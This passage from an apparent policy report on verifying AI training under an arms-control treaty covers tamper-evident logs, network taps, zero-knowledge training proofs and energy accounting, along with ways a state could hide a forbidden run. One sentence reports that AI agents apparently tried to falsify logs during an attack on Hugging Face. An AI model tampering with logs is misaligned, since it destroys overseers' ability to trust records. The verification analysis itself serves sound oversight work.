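Liu and Sharma worked with language models of 100 million to two billion weights, some trained on several machines. Their system calculates a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, adds it to a signed chain of records, and occasionally repeats an update exactly. On the largest model, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. With the same slowdown, the example run would take up to 34 days instead of 29.

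The weak point for arms control is the program that signs the records. It runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it because its code is deliberately hard to read. That may stop a dishonest researcher, but a government could assign a team of engineers to work out the code. *PoLO* (2025) lists forgery among the limitations of recording and repeating a run, along with privacy and overhead.

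Repeating training exactly would make forgery harder, because the Verifier would no longer have to accept results that are only close. It would also let the Prover recalculate old shards instead of storing them. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure. TPUs have long supported repeatable computation, whereas GPUs usually run faster if they can add numbers in any order. A Verifier would also need a trusted cluster with the same kind of chip, or the rounding differences would return.

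### Chips without the necessary security

No chipmaker is known to sell an accelerator that saves weight snapshots. The design needs chips that run only approved firmware and can prove it, block downgrades to older versions, and protect their signing keys. In 2023 Shavit wrote that many of the hundreds of thousands of accelerators already sold lacked such features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Those chips limit what the system can detect, since 10,000 of them could complete the example run in 289 days without saving any hashes.

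NVIDIA, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced newer accelerators with some of the features, including the ability to check their own firmware and protect a computation from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current generation of chips or the next would withstand an attack by a state. They point out that lone researchers with small budgets have defeated the security of leading companies' chips, and that manufacturers can't always repair such flaws after a sale. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A Verifier may also distrust the manufacturer, as China might distrust NVIDIA's firmware and the United States might distrust Huawei's.

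Shavit relies mainly on physical inspection to guard against these flaws. He expects most attacks on a chip's hardware to leave damage that inspectors can see, but an attack through a software flaw might leave none. A Prover could also hide records instead of forging them. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a permanent count of the records it has produced, perhaps by burning fuses. If the chip had counted nine and the Prover handed over eight, inspectors would know that one was missing.

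Older chips could save snapshots with the help of other hardware. Shavit suggests permanently attaching each accelerator to a secure processor that would manage the snapshots. Baker and colleagues also consider devices that record the traffic between chips. Such a device could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only a small random sample of the traffic.

| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
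|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot hash in the chip | The Prover, in the chip | It can't without defeating the firmware or destroying the chip | The life of the chip, or until newer hashes replace it | Physical tampering probably shows; use of a software flaw may not |
| Snapshot hash sent to the Verifier | The Verifier | It can't | As long as the Verifier keeps it | Yes, unless the Prover has obtained the chip's signing key |
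| Copied shard | The Prover | Minutes, but the hash remains | As long as the rules require | Yes, because an altered shard doesn't match the hash |
| Training transcript | The Prover | Minutes to hours, but the unexplained hash remains | Days or months, depending on the rules | Often, but no test is certain to catch every forgery |

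## Commitments to compute logs lodged between visits

Saving weight snapshots would require new hardware, but any data center could start protecting its ordinary logs now. Once an hour, the Prover would send the Verifier a 32-byte fingerprint of its latest logs. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the site's work, but at the next visit the Verifier could use it to check whether the Prover had changed or deleted any of those logs. Advance notice of a visit would then be less useful to the Prover, because it could still erase logs but the Verifier would already have their fingerprint.

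### Hashes, hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a 32-byte (256-bit) hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one.

Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash, so the Prover can hand over the hash and keep the file secret. Finding two files with the same hash is also infeasible, so the Prover can't produce a different file later and claim it was the original. For a 256-bit hash, it would take about 2^128 attempts by trial and error to find such a pair, or roughly 11 billion years at 10^21 attempts per second.

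The file stays secret only if it is hard to guess. Suppose a log entry records what percentage of a particular hour a particular chip was busy, as a whole number. Only 101 entries are possible, so the Verifier could hash them all and see which one matches. The Prover therefore has to attach a long random number to each entry and keep that number secret until inspectors ask for the entry.

A hash chain links records in order by including the previous hash in each new one:

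new hash = hash of (new record + previous hash).

If the Prover changes Monday's record, every hash after Monday changes too, so a Verifier who holds only Friday's hash can detect the change. But to check Monday's record, the Verifier has to work through all the records since then.

A Merkle tree makes it much cheaper to check one record. With four log entries, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

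1. The site hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them again. The result is the root, which commits the site to all four entries.
4. To prove that C was among them, the site hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The Verifier recalculates the root and compares it with the one it already holds.

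The Verifier never sees A, B or D. The proof contains one hash per level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so proofs stay short even for very large logs.

### Lodging the logs every hour

A data center could apply this to its logs in five steps:

1. Every hour, the site writes one entry for each accelerator, with its serial number, its job, how long it was busy and how much energy it used.
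2. The site builds a tree from these entries, combines the root with the previous hour's, signs the result and sends it to the inspectorate.
3. The inspectorate records when the root arrived, and the site stores the entries.
4. At the next visit, inspectors choose entries at random, and the site hands over each one with its proof.
5. The inspectors recalculate the root, then compare the entry with whatever other evidence they have.

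Hourly entries for 100,000 chips over 90 days total 216 million. A single tree for all of them would have 28 levels, so the proof for one entry would take 28 hashes, or about 900 bytes. The root would still be 32 bytes. With a separate tree for each hour, a proof takes 17 hashes, and the inspectorate stores 2,160 roots, about 69 kilobytes in total. At an assumed 200 bytes per entry, the Prover has to keep 43 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

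Suppose the Prover deletes every entry from the 29-day example run, nearly a third of the entries for the interval. If inspectors ask for ten entries at random, they have a 98% chance of asking for at least one that is missing. The agreement would have to treat a missing entry as a breach, because otherwise the Prover could blame a failed drive.

| What the Prover does | What the Verifier finds |
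|---|---|
| Changes an entry after sending the root | The entry doesn't match the root |
| Deletes an entry after sending the root | The Prover can't produce the entry |
| Stops sending roots | A gap within an hour |
| Writes a false entry before sending the root | A valid proof of a false entry |
| Uses accelerators that it never declared | Nothing |

If the Prover records the hidden run as a climate model, that false entry will therefore still match the lodged root. But the Prover has to choose this false description within the hour, before it knows what meter readings, images or staff accounts the Verifier will obtain. Without lodged roots, it could wait until the night before a visit and write logs to fit all of that evidence.

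### Earlier designs for tamper-evident logs

Computer scientists first designed such logs mainly to resist tampering by intruders. In a 1998 design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, a machine and a trusted server start with the same secret key. For each log entry, the machine uses the key to authenticate the entry, replaces the key with its hash, and deletes the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the noon key and can't work back to the morning's keys, so can't alter the morning's entries unnoticed. This property is called forward security.

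Forward security would help against an intruder who breaks in after logging has begun, such as the AI agents that reportedly tried to falsify logs during July's attack on Hugging Face. But a Prover controls its machines from the beginning and could copy the first key before the machine deletes it. Forward security therefore helps a Verifier only if the keys are in hardware that the Prover can't open.

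Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) does not assume that the log's owner is honest. In their design, the owner must prove that an entry is still in the log and that the current log extends an earlier version without changing it. For a log of 80 million entries, a proof took 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The owner can also delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would suit a Prover with sensitive records. If several governments shared verification, they would have to compare the roots they received, because a dishonest owner could show each of them a different log.

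### An escrow for treaty declarations

The same mathematics can protect a whole declaration. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) apply it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used for targeting if talks collapsed. Under the escrow, North Korea would put all its sites into a Merkle tree and hand over only the root, which fits on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one site at a time as negotiations progressed, and inspectors would check each one.

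The outer layer of each record gives a site's type, location and status, along with the hash of an inner layer that lists the site's warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could reveal the inner layer later, perhaps just before an inspection. The record also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

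The tree has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, although North Korea would probably declare only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the matching entry. If the entry listed no site, a special inspection would follow. This would give North Korea a reason to declare all its sites from the start.

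A data center could similarly reserve a place in its logs for every listed chip in every hour. The Prover would then have to record an idle chip as idle, so it couldn't hide a forbidden run by leaving it out. It would have to log a false entry, which a single reliable measurement could disprove.

Philippe and colleagues also suggest that a state could repeat its declaration periodically and include the previous one's hash each time, which would bind the state to its whole history of declarations. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a later system in which each side can challenge the other's past commitments about its warheads. In both designs, inspectors still have to check the declarations against real objects. Since a finished computation, unlike a warhead, is no longer there to inspect, a Verifier of AI training needs evidence from the time of the run.

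### Recording network traffic as it passes

False entries are possible because the Prover's own machines write the log. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to capture the traffic between accelerators and the outside world instead:

1. A splitter copies the light in the optical fiber that connects a group of accelerators to the rest of the network. A simple device called a network tap hashes the copied traffic without interpreting it.
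2. Both sides receive the hashes. The Prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The Prover stores the traffic, or everything it needs to reproduce it exactly, and declares what work it came from.
4. Later, the Verifier chooses hashes at random, and the Prover loads the matching traffic into isolated computers inside the data center. There are at least three sets of these, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party.
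5. Each set repeats the declared computation and checks whether it produces the recorded traffic. The computers release a result only if all the sets agree.

A false job name would no longer be enough to hide a training run. If the Prover declared a language model's training as a climate model, rerunning the climate model would not reproduce the traffic from the training.

The method is easiest to apply to inference, where a group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators. For training, the taps would have to surround a whole cluster or keep up with the much faster links over which chips combine their results. Cankaya expects that taps on those links would have to record random samples.

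A Prover might also try to bypass the taps, for example by sending signals over radio or power lines. Cankaya considers limiting such channels to below kilobits per second more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the example run's two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. A technician could carry them out on a drive in minutes, so the plan also requires continuous monitoring of who enters and which devices they touch.

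Some of the technology is already in use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. Cankaya considers fast hashing mostly solved in research but knows of no commercial product that does it for this purpose. The goal is a system that can be added to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Open questions include whether passive splitters work on the fastest links and how to install and power the taps securely. Baker and colleagues also list the taps and the analysis of tap data as unfinished research.

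Storage could be another obstacle. Until May 2026, US civilian agencies at the most demanding logging level had to keep complete network traffic for 72 hours. If inspectors came every 90 days, the Prover would have to keep its own traffic about 30 times as long, unless it could reproduce that traffic exactly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Cankaya would use such proofs instead of the isolated computers if they become practical, but existing ones are slow. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. That pass was inference rather than training, and zkLLM proved a simplified version of the arithmetic, without the rounding that happens on real chips.

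Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design for training that checks the real arithmetic:

1. Before the run, the Prover publishes hashes of its training procedure, data and starting weights.
2. The Verifier picks some of the data at random. The Prover trains on it for one step and proves that it followed the declared procedure.
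3. During the run, the accelerators hash selected intermediate results at every step, while taps hash the traffic between machines.
4. The Verifier commits to a secret random number before the run and reveals it only after the Prover's hashes are final. The number determines which steps to check.
5. The Prover repeats those steps and proves that randomly chosen values match both its own hashes and the taps'.

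Without the taps, the Prover could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. The proofs can also include a running total of FLOP, so a run that exceeded its declared limit would fail the check.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1-405B. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times the cost of training. The newer estimate is lower mainly because the Prover proves only small samples of the run. Proving one complete step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The other costs are projections.

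Sampling is effective against large violations. If the Prover trained on α times the declared data, Q random checks of the data would reveal it with probability

1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks are therefore enough for a 99% chance of catching a Prover that declared a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP but doubled the data to reach 10^26. But if one step in a million were false, checking 1,000 steps would find a false one only 0.1% of the time.

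The design can't yet cover many ways of training models, including reinforcement learning, training across several sites, and training models that use only some of their weights at a time. It also can't observe traffic between chips in the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the weight-correction calculations for a full language model in real chip arithmetic, which nobody has yet done. Their first target is a model with a million weights, a millionth as many as the model in the example run.

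Hardware errors complicate both this design and Cankaya's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips make about one silent error, a wrong answer with no reported fault, per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The example run would have 700 to 7,000 such errors. A Verifier that fully repeated 1,000 of its million steps could expect up to seven mismatches from an honest Prover. Cankaya warns that a cheater could use such errors as an excuse, while a Verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon make the agreement unworkable. Both sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

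Checking a run after it ends also depends on what the Prover has kept. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose storing the weights from the latest 100 steps, which cover about four minutes of the example run. Storing the weights from all million steps would take two exabytes. For a visit weeks later, the Prover would need to keep regular checkpoints and be able to repeat the steps between them exactly, or the Verifier could choose its samples remotely during the run, before the Prover deletes the data. Either way, if the Prover can't produce a sampled value, the Verifier should reject the run rather than draw another sample.

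### Testing old records with new methods

Baker and colleagues think the prospect of better tests for stored programs might deter long-running violations, even if the Prover knows today's tests are unreliable. Cankaya makes a similar argument for recorded traffic, since a cheater would have to anticipate what future software might look for.

Deterrence requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceed the expected gain. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone develops a test that would expose a particular forgery. If the Prover may delete its records after 90 days, the chance of exposure is about 5%. If it has to keep them for five years, the chance is 67%.

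Those figures overstate the deterrent effect on a government that wants a quick advantage. The model would be useful within months, while the penalty might come years later and fall on different leaders. The effect is probably stronger on a government that expects to stay in the agreement for a long time. North Korea's experience shows that newer methods can expose an old false declaration, but they didn't deter North Korea, which apparently hadn't expected them.

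Keeping every hourly checkpoint adds only about 0.3% to the cost of renting the chips, so cost would not prevent long storage. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting sensitive data within days, which would remove most of the deterrent that long storage provides. A Prover that heard about a better test could also destroy its records before anyone used the test on them. The hashes would reveal that records were missing, but the Prover might prefer being suspected of a violation to having it proven, unless the agreement punished missing records as severely as a forbidden run.

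Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Experts had expected for years that someone would find two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard, and researchers eventually found two such PDFs. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them is secure, and making new commitments if doubts arise. The parties would have to make the new commitments before the old function failed, while the original hashes could still show that the records were unchanged.

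| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodged roots | The Verifier | It can't | As long as the Verifier keeps them and the hash function is secure | Yes, against the Prover's signature |
| Log entries behind the roots | The Prover | Minutes, but the roots remain | As long as the rules require | Later changes show; entries that were false from the start don't |
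| Hashes from network taps | Both sides | It can't erase the Verifier's copy | As long as the Verifier keeps them | Yes, unless the Prover bypasses or compromises the tap |
| Recorded traffic | The Prover | Minutes to hours, but the hashes remain | Days to months, depending on the rules | Yes, against the taps' hashes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The Verifier | It can't | As long as the Verifier keeps them | Large violations probably show, but a few false steps may not; nobody has built the full system |

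## Cross-checking power, cooling and compute records

A Prover that submits hashes of its logs every hour can still record a forbidden training run in them as a climate model. But the run also draws electricity, heats the cooling system and occupies accelerators. Accurate records of these agree with each other apart from measurement errors, so a Prover that invents a false history has to make it consistent with every independent record of the same hours. The IAEA first doubted North Korea's declaration because of a similar mismatch between its plutonium and its waste.

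Agreement between the records is weak evidence if the Prover controls all of them, and a mismatch doesn't show which record is false. Measurement errors can also hide work, and at a very large site they can hide more than the whole example run.

### From the electricity bill to the list of jobs

Five balances connect the energy that a site buys to the jobs that it declares:

1. Energy bought + energy generated on site + energy drawn from batteries = energy for servers + energy for cooling + losses in electrical equipment.
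2. Heat removed ≈ energy used inside the building.
3. Energy for servers = energy for accelerators + energy for processors, memory, network equipment and fans.
4. Energy for accelerators = idle energy + (operations × energy per operation).
5. Operations = operations in declared jobs + unexplained operations.

The Verifier wants to know the last term, and the errors in all the earlier balances affect it.

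Utilities usually hold records for the first balance. For the second, a site that cools its servers with water can measure the heat directly:

heat per second = 4,186 joules × kilograms of water per second × temperature rise in °C.

Carrying away 140 megawatts of heat takes about 3.3 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. If the inlet and outlet thermometers were each wrong by 0.1 °C in opposite directions, the calculated heat would be wrong by 2%.

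Water bills are a rougher check, but the water company holds them. Baker and colleagues cite 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt-hour for cooling systems that evaporate water. At that rate, cooling the example run would evaporate or drain away 175 to 281 million liters. Other sites use chillers, which avoid this water use but need more electricity.

A small experiment in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) illustrates the third balance. It compared a GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug while a desktop computer ran 49 workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the plug's readings were 68–80 watts higher than the GPU's. The gap rose to 180–230 watts when some of the programs designed to evade detection kept the computer's main processor busy, because only the plug's readings included that processor's power use. In a data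 center, normal differences between thousands of servers would make such a gap harder to notice.

### Three forms of compute accounting

Compute accounting succeeds if the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult to show with most ways of classifying work. Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, describe three versions of compute accounting.

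The first assumes that declared jobs ran efficiently. The Verifier counts the hours that accelerators were active, then subtracts

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation in this formula counts only the operations the model requires. The Verifier should assume a high value, because a low one would let the Prover claim more hours than the job needed.

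The second version estimates operations from power. The Verifier adds up, over every moment in the interval,

power × operations per joule,

and compares the total with

operations accounted for = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation).

Hardware utilisation also counts repeated calculations. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. If a program repeats the whole prediction step, it performs eight FLOP per weight per token instead of six, so the ratio of calculations performed to calculations required is 4/3. The safest assumption for the Verifier is a ratio of 1, but honest developers would then have to stop repeating calculations, which would make their training less efficient. Inference doesn't normally repeat calculations, so this assumption suits it better.

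In the third version, the Verifier again counts active chip-hours, but accepts only those in which the chip's power use, or another physical measurement, followed the pattern expected of the declared job. The Verifier could learn this pattern by running the job on similar chips. A Prover might respond by finding a way to do the job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern. Baker and colleagues recommend research on whether this is possible.

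Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty in the first version. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. A declared job of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3 million H100-hours at 90% and 278 million at 1%. The difference is enough for almost four example runs. Past results on similar clusters and theoretical models of the job can narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain.

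### The example run at a very large site

At a utilisation of 40%, the example run takes 69.4 million H100-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a figure of 1.4 kilowatts allows as much again for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The run then uses

69.4 million hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 97 gigawatt-hours.

The earlier estimate of 90 gigawatt-hours used 1.3 kilowatts per chip. That small difference in assumed overhead is worth five million chip-hours.

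Newer chips need less energy for the same run. NVIDIA's B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and draws up to 1,000 watts. With the same utilisation and allowance for overheads, the run would take 31 million chip-hours and 62 gigawatt-hours. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both figures.

A 946-megawatt site, the size of xAI's Colossus 2, could use 2,043 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. The example run on H100s would use just under 5% of that. The table compares the run's energy use with possible errors at such a site. The last two rows are based on assumed ranges, not measurements.

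| Quantity at a 946-megawatt site over 90 days | Gigawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Example run on H100s | 97 |
| Example run on B200s, 16-bit | 62 |
| Example run on B200s, 8-bit | 31 |
| Billing meter and its transformers all wrong in the same direction (0.8%) | 16 |
| Cooling-water thermometers wrong by 0.1 °C each (2%) | 41 |
| Total energy is somewhere between 1.2 and 1.3 times the servers' energy | 131 |
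| Energy of the declared jobs is uncertain by 10% | 204 |

Meter error is therefore a minor problem. Much of it cancels when the Verifier compares one interval with the next, because a meter that reads slightly high usually keeps doing so.

Cooling is harder to account for because its share of total power use changes with the weather and the equipment's age. The Verifier could avoid most of this uncertainty by metering the servers separately from the cooling. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the units that distribute power to each server. They note that a whole data center might need only a few standard electricity meters, while measuring each accelerator precisely may require a redesigned server.

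The largest error comes from the declared jobs. The site could power about 676,000 H100s, which provide 1.46 billion chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the Prover declares enough work to fill them all at 40% utilisation, but its engineers have secretly reached 42%. The declared work then leaves 69.5 million chip-hours free, almost exactly what the example run needs. The Prover could fit that run in even though every declared job was genuine and every chip was busy throughout.

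The comparison is easier over shorter periods. A run on 100,000 H100s would draw 140 of the site's 946 megawatts while it lasted, or 15%. The Prover could respond by spreading the run over the full 90 days on 32,000 chips, which would bring the share back to 5%. A forbidden run is also harder to hide at a smaller site, where the same percentage error covers less energy. At a site with only 100,000 H100s, the same run would account for nearly a third of the energy used in 90 days, so even a 10% error couldn't conceal it.

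### How much computation a joule can buy

The second form of accounting needs the energy cost of an operation. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on NVIDIA A100s, an older data-center GPU. They varied one property of the calculation at a time:

- The number format changed the cost by a factor of 13.5.
- The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.88.
- Where the chip stored the data changed it by a factor of 1.04, although they expect a larger effect in programs that depend more heavily on memory.

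Across all combinations, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Even 16-bit operations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The GPU's idle power also varied from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Results from three more A100s of the same type agreed to within 2–3%, so most of the uncertainty came from the calculation rather than differences between chips.

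These ranges limit what a Verifier can conclude from energy alone. The hidden operations that an energy reading can't rule out are at most

[(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy] ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues combined both limits and expressed the result as a share of the operations the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. When the Verifier knows only the energy and the number format, the combined limit is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

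The figure of 1.16 is a theoretical worst case that may combine conditions no real program could achieve together. To test it, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy. One run in each pair did only the declared work, while the other did the same declared work with less energy and used the rest for hidden work. Every run with hidden work passed the energy check. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the weakness exists even if no real program could reach 1.16.

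### Hidden work declared as other work

The main way to evade detection at a monitored site is to attribute the energy used by hidden jobs to declared ones. The Prover can overstate the resources that genuine jobs used, or invent jobs. In either case, the electricity, heat and chip-hour records all agree, and only the description of the work is false.

Re-running samples of the declared jobs in a trusted cluster would expose invented results and show how much energy the genuine jobs need. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far this and further restrictions would lower the limit. The table converts their shares into example runs for two H100 sites operating for 90 days. This conversion is only a guide to scale, because they measured single A100s and did not extend the result to whole facilities.

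| What the Verifier knows, each row adding to the last | Limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity | Example runs at 946 megawatts | Example runs at 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and number format | 1.16 | 61 | 9 |
| Energy of declared jobs, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the tested language-model calculations | 0.071 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
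| The GPU was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues think is likely for training a frontier model, the first two limits fall to 0.66 and 0.23. Even the last row of the table would leave room for three example runs at the larger site.

Re-execution is also less helpful than it appears in the second row. A chip's voltage rises with its clock speed, and at a higher voltage it uses more energy per operation. The Prover controls both the voltage and the clock speed. If the Verifier re-executes a job without knowing the original clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might reveal the speed, but no method of determining it is ready for use.

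Baker and colleagues consider three ways to exaggerate the computation in a declared job, and a reply to each:

| Exaggeration | Reply |
|---|---|
| Declaring the same job, or nearly the same job, several times | Search for near-duplicates and require them to be rare |
| Declaring calculations that contribute nothing to the result | Examine the program for unused steps, and compare the model's performance with scaling laws |
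| Declaring inference whose answers the Prover can predict more cheaply | Require the intermediate results to be repeatable as well as the answers |

They expect the second to be the hardest to detect, because honest programs also contain wasteful steps and scaling laws are imprecise. Simple re-execution doesn't show whether the Prover originally carried out the useless steps, because a padded program gives the right answer either way.

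Power measurements can also be ambiguous because the same reading may correspond to different numbers of operations for training and inference. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and a second server's fits either 200 of training or 100 of inference. A Prover could claim 100 units of training on the first and 100 of inference on the second, while actually doing 200 of inference on the first and 200 of training on the second. Baker and colleagues would prevent this by rejecting combinations of claims that use the servers inefficiently.

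Inspectors could also reduce the amount of computing that needs an explanation. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but can't exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. If four fifths of the 946-megawatt site worked under such limits, the accounts would have to cover only 409 gigawatt-hours. A 10% error would then be 41 gigawatt-hours, less than half the energy used by the example run on H100s. But advances in training across slow connections could weaken this protection, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster link.

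### Matching signatures on a working GPU

The third form of accounting now has a first experimental test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier classifiers, which had learned from examples of training, caught most disguises but were much less reliable against a few that they had not met before. Kimpson instead built the check from recordings of permitted work only:

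1. A program learns the patterns of the declared work, which in this test was inference and idling.
2. Separate recordings of declared work set a threshold for how unusual a five-second stretch may look.
3. The program then monitors the GPU and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained hidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the models were small, and the simulated Prover did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

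The reference recordings are the weak point. When they omitted the idle state, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so inspectors would know at once that something was wrong. Including training in the recordings by mistake is more dangerous because it causes no alarms. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold made one form of hidden training undetectable. The monitor still recognised ordinary training, so testing it with that would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control what ran during the reference recordings and repeat them whenever the declared work changed.

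### False alarms against honest operators

Each form of accounting can cast suspicion on an honest Prover. Suppose the Verifier cautiously assumes 50% utilisation, but an honest operator of the 946-megawatt site achieves only 40%. A fifth of the chip-hours would then be unexplained. These 292 million hours would be enough for four example runs. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what operators achieve in practice, and helping inefficient operators improve. That help would transfer technology to a rival, which might be politically difficult. Some operators also choose low utilisation because it lets them answer users faster.

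One false alarm every 8.8 hours is acceptable for a single GPU, but at that rate 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 an hour. A large training run would affect many chips at once, so the Verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when they were unusually common. This would be less reliable if legitimate changes, such as a software update, affected thousands of chips at once.

Long observation creates a similar problem, because repeated tests eventually produce a false alarm by chance. In their simulations of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues combined successive five-minute results with a method that limits the total risk of a false alarm, however long the Verifier watches. With the limit set at 0.1%, three of 2,000 simulated days of honest operation triggered an alarm. The method protects only against random variation, so equipment with a regular cycle of its own, such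 as a faulty power controller, could still set off the alarm every day.

An unexplained remainder therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues would begin by asking for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. Inspectors could then rerun more jobs from the suspicious hours, interview the staff who were on duty, or ask for more detailed records. In extreme cases the Verifier could demand a pause while it investigates. *How to Catch a GPU* describes switching chips off as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubt, since inspectors can confirm that a hall has no power without knowing anything about its software. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling all 676,000 H100s would cost about $32 million a day, so a Verifier that demanded pauses over weak evidence would soon lose the operators' cooperation.

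| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling flow and temperature readings | The Prover | Minutes, plus the time to find backups | Weeks to years, depending on settings | Yes, if they differ from the electricity records by more than the measurement error |
| Water bills | The water company | It can't alone; a state could order it | Probably years, as business records | Only large differences, because water use per megawatt-hour varies widely |
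| Declared operations and chip-hours | Both sides, once the Prover has declared them | It can't erase the Verifier's copy | As long as the Verifier keeps it | Only if the hidden work exceeds the uncertainty about utilisation and energy |
| Current recordings from the Verifier's probes | The Verifier | It can't | As long as the Verifier keeps them | Usually, if the reference recordings are complete and free of training |
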